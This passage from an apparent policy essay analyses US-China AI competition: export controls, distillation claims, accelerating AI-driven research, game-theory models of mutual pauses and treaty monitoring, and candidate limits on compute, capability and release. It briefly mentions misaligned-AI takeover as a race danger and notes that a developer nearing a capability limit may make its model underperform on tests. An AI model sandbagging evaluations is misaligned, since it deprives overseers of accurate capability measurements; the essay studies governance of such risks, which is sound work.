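The same rule formally cancelled most of the Biden framework, including its control on model weights. Its stated purpose is also broader than the purpose stated in 2022. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government now wants to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. That aim covers Chinese companies even if they have no military customers.

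### Buying time or losing trust

The safety argument for chip export controls is that they give American developers more time to make their models safe. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and American companies design the best ones. If China cannot get enough of them, its developers stay further behind, and American developers can use some of their lead for testing and safeguards without being overtaken. The controls also give Washington something to offer, because it could relax them in return for a limit that China would otherwise refuse.

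Events in late 2026 give this some support. 祁 lists compute among the reasons for the wider American lead, and Chinese developers had the most trouble with long, complex tasks that use a lot of it. But a lead improves safety only if the extra time is used for that purpose. So far, American companies have used most of the time to go faster. Despite the September slowdowns, they released a series of stronger models in the following two months.

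The opposing argument is that the controls make a future agreement harder to reach. A cap on training would preserve whatever lead one country had over the other at signing. If China already believes that the United States wants to hold it down, a cap would look like another attempt to do so, presented as a safety measure. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing takes safety seriously in its public statements but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told them that China regards America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

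The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. They encourage China to make its own chips, and the more it makes, the less Washington can offer later. They also lead to smuggling, and the owners of smuggled chips in China have strong reasons to hide them, which would complicate a treaty that requires both sides to declare their computing capacity.

Export controls don't destroy all trust, though. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties with it. Washington and Beijing also kept talking about AI in 2026 despite the controls. The controls probably increase what Washington must concede to get a deal, since Beijing will want them relaxed in exchange for any limit. Washington can make that concession only if it treats the controls as negotiable, and the purpose stated in the November rule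 suggests that it does not.

### Accusations of copying

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means sending a strong model large numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. This doesn't require access to the strong model's weights. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The agencies added that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

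Nobody outside the companies can say how much of China's progress came from copying. 祁 attributes most of it to better algorithms, model designs and training methods, but also thinks American efforts to limit distillation now force Chinese companies to rely more on their own compute and data. The gap widened as the restrictions tightened, though it would probably have widened somewhat anyway because of the new American models and the shortage of chips.

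The effect of an American pause depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American outputs. If they rely on them heavily, they would also slow down when American companies stopped releasing stronger models, and the United States would lose less by stopping first than it fears. If they have caught up mostly through their own work, they could continue without American help. American officials tend to argue both that China advances by copying and that it would race ahead if America paused. Both claims may be partly true, but the more China's progress depends on copying, the weaker the case that it would race ahead.

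### The time that diplomacy has

METR based its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on 11 weeks of work inside the company, during which its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

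The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

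Diplomacy does not speed up when AI development does. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If two governments took two years to negotiate a limit, the best score would rise by 28 points at that rate, or by 56 at twice the rate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about 8 points apart, so the models a treaty was written to cover could easily be out of use by the time it was signed.

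A faster pace also makes a lead of the same length more valuable. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the old rate and 16 at double the rate, so a country that stays seven months behind is worse off than before and has more reason to worry about what its rival could do with its advantage. The response window also shrinks, because at twice the pace a state could make as much progress during the four months' notice in Finke's proposal as it once made in eight.

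If AI does more of the research, the leader may also pull further ahead, because the best models help to build their successors. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from METR's finding to a scenario in which full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve AI without people, arrives in less than a year. Mowshowitz calls the extrapolation naive and allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR's range is too wide to support a date. Even at 1.4 times the old pace, governments that wait for certainty will have less time to act once they have it.

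### Whether China is in the same race

The United States and China may have different aims, though the argument so far has assumed that they want the same thing. The American government says it aims to win, and it titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. China's main programme of the same year, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI in industry, science, public services and daily life, with targets of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. On one view, China therefore cares less about building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than about putting good enough AI into factories, hospitals and phones.

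The two countries' spending and effort fit this fairly well. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure, while American investors put most of their money into developers and data centres. Bloomberg Intelligence found that American labs push performance as far as their chips allow, whereas Chinese firms give up some performance for efficiency. China's weak demand for H200 chips also looks odd if Beijing is in a hurry. If it expected superintelligence within two or three years and thought the first to build it would dominate the world, it would presumably want every chip it could buy now instead of waiting for domestic ones, and it would not let its best companies give their model weights away to Americans.

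But China could also behave this way if it were racing. A country short of chips has to be efficient whatever its aims, and a follower gains more than a leader from publishing its models. By refusing H200s, China may be accepting a few slow years at the start of a longer race in order to end its dependence on American suppliers. Chinese companies also act as though the frontier matters to them, and their government has done little to stop them. Moonshot built the largest open-weight model in the world, others rented chips abroad or trained on smuggled ones, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

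On the available evidence, Beijing probably does not have a crash programme for superintelligence, but it would act if it thought the United States was about to build it. China's strategy is therefore partly a response to America's, and the more often American officials describe a race that only one country can win, the more reason China has to join it.

If China's priority is wide use of AI, it could also accept some limits, such as a cap on the largest training runs, and lose little for now, as long as its companies could keep selling and improving their existing applications. American negotiators could test this by offering such a cap. If the offer included some change to the chip controls, a refusal would be better evidence of China's aims than the wording of its plans.

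## When mutual restraint pays, and how long it can last

If Washington offered Beijing a cap on training, each government would have to decide whether to keep to it without knowing what the other would do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what each government would have to believe for restraint to be in its own interest, though it can't predict what either would decide.

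### Two ways to rank four outcomes

Aldia and Berun can each hold back or race, so there are four possible outcomes. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to Aldia and the second is its value to Berun.

| | Berun holds back | Berun races |
|---|---|---|
| **Aldia holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Aldia races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Berun holds back, Aldia gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If Berun races, Aldia gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Aldia therefore does better by racing whatever Berun does, and the same is true for Berun. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because each side still gains by breaking it.

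Many supporters of an American race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task, see the world roughly this way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the same table and changes it in three steps. Its argument depends only on the order of the numbers.

The first change cuts the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. A race increases several dangers at once, including a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the strongest system, and a war to stop a rival from building it. Solving misalignment would leave the other dangers in place. Racing also undermines safety research. A test that finds a model too dangerous is of little use to a country that can't stop without falling behind, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation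 of models. A mutual race is therefore worse for both sides than it was before the change, but each still gains by racing.

The second change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, so racing against a country that holds back is worth no more than holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing slightly ahead would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. That advantage is the usual reason to race. A country might need to be many steps ahead to get it, and a rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

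Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can also work together on safety and misuse and may reduce the risk of war.

| | Berun holds back | Berun races |
|---|---|---|
| **Aldia holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Aldia races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Aldia now does best by holding back if Berun does, but still does best by racing if Berun races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing course alone, and which of them happens depends on trust.

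Two governments could agree that they are in a stag hunt and still race, because the order of the payoffs does not determine how much trust each side needs. If the payoffs in the second table were accurate, Aldia should hold back whenever it thought Berun was more than one-third likely to do the same. But if Aldia feared conquest, the value it placed on holding back alone might fall from 0 to −9. The order of the payoffs would be unchanged and the game would still be a stag hunt, but Aldia would need to be more than 83 per cent sure that Berun would hold back.

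The third step is the weakest part of the case. Mutual restraint is worth 5 partly because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that the two countries can check and enforce what they agree, which is the hardest thing to arrange. Their second step is more persuasive, but it depends on a guess about how large a lead must be to be decisive. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. That last claim fits China's behaviour so far, since its strategy is partly a response to America's.

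### How bad a loss of control would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. They try to calculate when the countries would face something better than a prisoner's dilemma. Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

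Four quantities determine the result. The capability gap is the leader's head start, which improves its odds of winning. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe victory, so a C of 2 means a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and how anyone could build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a country's odds.

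A country that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe, while one that races moves faster but has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure themselves after looking at several surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 10 per cent or more. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable choice given that range, but 8 or 25 per cent would be too.

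Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both countries choose the same policy. A country does best to answer a pause with a pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

and to pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

Suppose Aldia and Berun are equally capable (q = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. If the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of victory, each country races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this preemption, and the prisoner's dilemma is one form of it. If the harm would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. They call this trust, and it is the stag hunt again. Above 8.9 times, each country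 pauses even if the other races, which they call safe harmony.

Their fourth situation, subversion, requires a clear leader. If Aldia's lead is big enough for it to win 88 per cent of the time when both choose the same policy, it will pause at any cost above about 1.4, even if Berun races, because Aldia is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. Berun will probably lose unless it cuts corners, so it keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those two costs, Aldia pauses while Berun races.

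Less extreme stakes make restraint easier. If the two countries are equal but the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the risk is 5 per cent rather than 15 per cent, the cost at which mutual restraint becomes possible nearly doubles, from 1.6 to 2.9.

In this model, if both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, and gets the winner's advantage. That describes two very careful projects better than it describes a halt. Governments would find such an arrangement more attractive than a real pause, so the model probably makes restraint look easier than it is.

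Governments also act on what they believe the cost to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing statements by leading researchers, opinion polls and the new testing institutes. But polls of Americans are weak evidence of what officials in Beijing think, and mutual restraint requires both governments to be worried. If Aldia put the cost at 5 and Berun put it at 1, Berun would race whatever Aldia did. Aldia would then race too, because 5 is below the 8.9 at which it would pause against a racing rival. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences of belief to future work.

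Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar result in a model where two competing companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race if the risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research if it is high. In between, either behavior can sustain itself. In one example, safety advances at half the top speed of capability, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The intermediate range then runs from 0.5 to 1 on the paper's measure of the danger of racing.

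In this middle range, each company holds back because speeding up would start a race once its rival found out. This deterrent works only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh show that when companies keep new models hidden for a fixed time before releasing them, restraint survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a company build up a lead before its rival can respond. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. States can hide a project for longer than a company that needs customers, so secrecy should be at least as great a problem between governments.

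### An experiment with human players

These models assume that players calculate correctly. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran a company in a race to develop a technology.

In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

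Only winners who had played unsafely risked losing all their points from the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played unsafely in every round, and half that for one who had done so in half the rounds.

The race lasts nine rounds on average. If both players always choose safe, each expects 59 points: half the prize (50) plus nine. If both always choose unsafe, each expects 68 points (50 plus 18) multiplied by the chance of avoiding the setback. Mutual safety is worth more once the maximum risk, r, exceeds about 13 per cent, because 68 × (1 − r) is then less than 59.

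At a risk of 13 per cent, however, a player still gains by cheating. A player who always chooses unsafe against someone who always chooses safe expects 121.6 × (1 − r) points, where r is the risk. That is more than the 59 points each player gets from mutual safety until the risk reaches about 51 per cent. For players who stick to one option throughout, the race is a prisoner's dilemma between 13 and 51 per cent and a stag hunt between 51 and about 92 per cent. The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent were both in the stag hunt range. Mutual risk-taking was worth 27 points to each player in the first group and 7 in the second, compared with 59 for mutual safety in both.

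Even so, most choices were unsafe. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent at both 60 and 90 per cent. The data did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance, that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60 and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

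They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. A player whose opponent had just played unsafe had more than twice the odds of doing the same in the next round. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Because they searched for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

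A player in the race whose opponent always played safe could also choose unsafe once, play safe from then on and win by half a step. With nine rounds, one unsafe choice carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. A treaty that lets small violations pass can therefore fail even when large ones would be foolish.

The players were anonymous strangers competing for a few pounds, and they had no way to make an agreement. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control over advanced AI could hurt everyone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often governments would cheat. It does show that people can fail to reach a better outcome open to them, and that one player's risk-taking tends to lead the other to take risks too.

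### The price of deterring a secret advance

Good enough monitoring can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, if both sides will pay for it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring a pause would need and how that changes over time. Gan had in mind proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

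Gan's example is a 36-month pause between two countries, a leader and a follower, here called Aldia and Berun. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the strongest AI at a further 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond. A catastrophe would reduce both values to zero. Its probability is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoff is the chance of survival times the combined value of survival and any control it has, minus its costs.

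| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and gets no response | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

With no monitoring, both countries would cheat. Suppose they agree on a level of monitoring that would expose a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. If Aldia discovers that Berun is cheating within Aldia's response window of w months, it can restart its own development, and both countries get 1.0, as in an ordinary race. Berun has reason to believe Aldia would restart, because Aldia gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

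Findings come at random, so Berun's chance of avoiding discovery for w months is e^(−mw). If it cheats, it expects 1.0 plus a further 2.2 multiplied by that chance. If it complies, it gets 2.5. Cheating therefore stops paying when

2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, or m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

The shorter the response window, the more monitoring the agreement needs. But monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. This limits monitoring to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month, an average of one every 18 months. The agreement needs at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the response window in months, so it can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

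Deterrence in this example takes surprisingly little monitoring. With a response window of 12 months, 0.032 findings a month is enough. That rate gives Aldia only a 32 per cent chance of catching Berun in time, but Berun would gain just 0.7 if it got away with cheating and lose 1.5 if it didn't. Berun's 68 per cent chance of success is still frightening for Aldia's generals, who can't be sure that Berun has made the same calculation. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, the two countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either is willing to pay for.

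### Why time runs out

Aldia's response window depends on how quickly Berun could catch up. Berun starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from Aldia's, which Gan calls diffusion. Its own research adds the same amount each month, while diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so diffusion helps less as Berun gets closer. If Aldia stops, Berun therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated that, for both to hold, diffusion must supply 81 per cent of Berun's progress at the start.

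Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. Their models stay the same, so the visible gap doesn't change, but Berun could close it faster with each passing month. A secret project would need 12 months to catch up if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

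An inspection system that was fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore be too slow later, even if it works just as well. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret project, Aldia can still respond in time to one that starts on the first day, but if the project starts a year into the pause, Berun will have overtaken Aldia by the time inspectors find it.

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the countries could still deter each other, but deterring Berun would take more monitoring than the pause is worth. At month 24, for example, cooperation is worth only 0.70 to each country, net of monitoring, compared with 1.0 for an open race.

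| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Aldia needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Aldia needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| Berun has as much compute as Aldia | It cannot start |

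Halving the cost of monitoring halves the critical window to 3.45 months, and the pause then lasts almost to its planned end. At month 31.8, so little of the pause is left that Aldia would restart on schedule before a new secret project could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months Aldia has even on the first day. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and are willing to spend more on monitoring.

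Rivals have less time for a pause when they are closer together. If Berun had as much compute as Aldia and were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from Aldia. No pause could then start at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost. Aldia's voters may be more willing to accept a pause once Berun has nearly caught up and the race looks hard to win, but by then the pause would be much harder to protect.

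### When slowing down alone backfires

Gan also simulated what happens if only the leader slows down. The simulation covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. This estimate is high mainly because Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leader's development alone carries a 75 per cent risk.

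If Aldia passes a law that caps the monthly risk from its own AI, the risk from Aldia's models alone falls from 75 to 65 per cent. But the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80 to 97 per cent. Requiring Aldia's researchers to use older models lowers Aldia's own risk to 68 per cent but raises the combined risk to 87 per cent.

The problem is that both rules slow Aldia down most near the end, when its models are already very capable and therefore dangerous. Aldia then spends longer with dangerous models, and Berun, which has no such rule, has time to build equally dangerous ones. Berun accounts for 47 percentage points of the 97 per cent under the monthly cap, compared with 13 of the 80 per cent in an open race.

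Other slowdowns work much better. If Aldia stops for 12 months at the beginning and puts its effort into safety research, the combined risk falls to 29 per cent. If it instead limits capability research to 5 per cent of its compute throughout and gives 25 per cent to safety, the risk is 41 per cent. A government that wants to slow its own companies without an agreement should therefore do it early or steadily throughout, rather than wait until the models become frightening.

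By these figures, a mutual pause of 12 months brings the risk down to 27 per cent, only slightly below the 29 per cent Aldia can reach on its own. An agreement is useful because it allows a longer pause. Aldia can't stop alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a mutual pause of 24 months would cut the risk to about 7 per cent. A mutual pause of 36 months would cut it to 2.3 per cent, but at the original monitoring cost, a pause planned for 36 months can hold only until month 18.9. Cheaper monitoring would help the countries complete it.

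These gains depend heavily on what happens after one country wins the race. Gan assumes that the winner removes the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the loser instead carries on until it has built the same kind of AI, the risk is 99 per cent in an open race, 94 per cent after Aldia's solo pause and 79 per cent after a mutual pause of 24 months. In that case, a pause would need a plan for what happens after it ends.

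Aldia can also give itself more time by slowing Berun down. Halving the rate at which Berun learns from Aldia's research would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of Berun's own research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, would lengthen it only to 13.3. In this scenario Aldia gains more time by guarding its research than by restricting hardware, though Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either.

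### How far to trust month 18.9

Month 18.9 comes from an example with invented payoffs, and Gan does not offer it as a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the result is sensitive to such choices. If Aldia expected to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of 50, Berun would gain less from the pause and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would fail before the end of month 3.

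Greater danger does not always help an agreement hold, either. The game uses a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance is 80 per cent in Gan's simulation. When the game uses the simulated risks, Aldia would at first rather let Berun win than restart the race, so Berun has no reason to fear being caught cheating. Aldia's threat to restart the race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. Roussel and colleagues found that fear of catastrophe makes countries hold back, but in Gan's game the same fear can also make a country unwilling to punish a cheat.

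Each country in these models is also a single decision-maker with fixed goals. A real government has to deal with companies that want to resume work, armed forces that suspect the other side and voters who may replace it during the pause. The models also leave out third countries. Scher and colleagues expected another contender to catch up within a couple of years of a halt by the United States and China, which is not much later than month 18.9.

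Gan's calculation mostly concerns cheating by the follower, Berun. Gan assumes that if the leader, Aldia, cheated, Berun would always have 12 months to respond. But Aldia's compute also grows during the pause, so a secret project there would go faster the later it began. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to make Aldia's lead decisive, Berun's response window would shrink too, and the pause could hold only until month 12.4.

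Gan treats a temporary lead as decisive. Of Gan's assumptions, this one worries me least for the arithmetic and most for the interpretation, and it would be out of place in a treaty text.

In the example, Berun succeeds once it passes Aldia's frozen models, even if Aldia later retakes the lead. Gan found that if Berun cheated from the first day and Aldia waited out all 36 months, Berun would pass Aldia during the pause. Aldia would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6, because Berun's research runs at only 13 per cent of Aldia's pace. If only that milestone matters, Berun's cheating would never be decisive and Aldia could accept a much longer pause. The shorter limit would apply if Berun could use a few months' lead to disable Aldia's data centres or defences.

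The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Both assumptions make the agreement look better than it would otherwise, since a mistaken accusation could restart the race and a government may object more to foreign inspectors than to their cost.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because in every variation Gan tried in which the countries had any time to respond at the start, they had less time after two years. Finke's proposed treaty and the pause in Plan A would both last five years, so each would need monitoring to get faster or cheaper over time, or a way to stop the response window from shrinking. The window shrinks in Gan's model because compute keeps growing. If Aldia and Berun also agreed to stop adding chips, a secret project in the second year would have no more compute than one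 on the first day, but inspectors would have to count chips as well as look for forbidden training.

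## Choosing what to limit and how to measure it

A freeze on new chips would slow a secret project, but Aldia and Berun could limit other things too. They could cap the compute used in a single training run, a model's abilities in tests, or how well it predicts text. They could also restrict research or the release of models. For a limit to be useful, the thing it restricts has to track the danger fairly closely, and inspectors from both countries have to be able to measure that thing and get the same answer.

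| Limit on | What inspectors would measure | Who has the figure first | Could a rival state read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in a training run | The developer and the data centre's owner | Yes, with access to data centres |
| Tested capability | Results on tests and simulated attacks | The developer | Only with access to the model |
| Predictive performance | Average error on unseen text | The developer | Only with the model and an agreed text |
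| Research activity | Staff, experiments and rate of improvement | The developer | Hardly, without people inside the company |
| Deployment | Which models are on sale or free to download | Everyone | Yes, except for internal use |

### Compute thresholds and why they age

Two compute thresholds are already law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ and counts both initial training and later refinement, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Both thresholds trigger duties but allow larger training runs. If a threshold is out of date, these laws burden some developers needlessly and miss others, whereas a treaty that banned larger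 runs could allow a dangerous model to be trained.

Compute is a suitable thing for rivals to limit because an outsider can calculate what a given number of chips can do. Suppose Berun has 10,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they would take 20 million seconds, or about 230 days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If Aldia knows how many chips Berun has, it can calculate the earliest date such a run could finish.

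A compute limit also applies before the dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A limit that inspectors can check only after training may therefore come too late.

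A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from threefold, which Scher and colleagues cite, to sixtyfold, according to Barnett. To keep banning equally capable models, Aldia and Berun would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ operations after two years to about 10²⁴ at the slowest rate, or 3 × 10²¹ at the fastest. Existing legal thresholds already miss some capable models. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost matched Grok 3 but took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below both the European and Californian thresholds.

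Aldia and Berun could try to slow this erosion by restricting research, but they would have to know which research causes it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. A ban on publishing new model designs would have missed the larger source of these gains. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

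Developers can also improve a model without more pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models, for example, improve when they run for longer on each question, and that computation takes place after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that regulation would become more diffuse once progress no longer came from pretraining alone.

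### Tests, research and release

A limit on capabilities comes closest to addressing what governments fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a type of test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Some developers' safety frameworks already list such capabilities as unacceptable without sufficient safeguards.

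Ordinary tests become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used set of questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached only 90.2, and the newsletter Understanding AI explains that nobody can honestly get much above 93 because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. If a treaty had banned models that scored above 95, no developer would have broken it. A developer close to a limit also has a reason to make its model do badly, which it seldom has when advertising a product. Aldia would also be reluctant to share a thorough biological test with Berun, because the test is partly a guide to making the weapon.

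Anthropic already uses the speed of research as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy applies when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A threshold of this kind addresses the danger of AI building its own successors more directly than a test score does, but research speed is very hard to measure. METR's range for Anthropic was 1.1 to 2.9, which extends well to either side of a limit of two, and an inspector from a rival state would have less access than METR had.

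Governments could limit the research itself instead of its speed. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But researchers can move abroad, and a state would have trouble proving that it has no classified programme. Interviews would also miss research that AI systems do by themselves.

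Release is the easiest thing to observe, because Berun can see what Aldia's companies sell by buying it. A ban on publishing the weights of certain models would be as easy to check. But a limit on release would not cover the models that companies and armies keep for their own use, so it could reduce misuse by the public while the race continued in private.

### Rival companies propose a limit

The most detailed recent proposals for a limit have come from companies and their employees. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other frontier companies signed a joint statement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among the calls that preceded OpenAI's own proposal. The statement did not bind any employer, but because the signatories worked for competitors, it shows that support for restraint was not confined to one company's strategy.

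Dario Amodei, a chief executive, took up the idea in his September essay "We must pace the frontier", arguing for slower growth in capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mostly protect the profits of leading companies.

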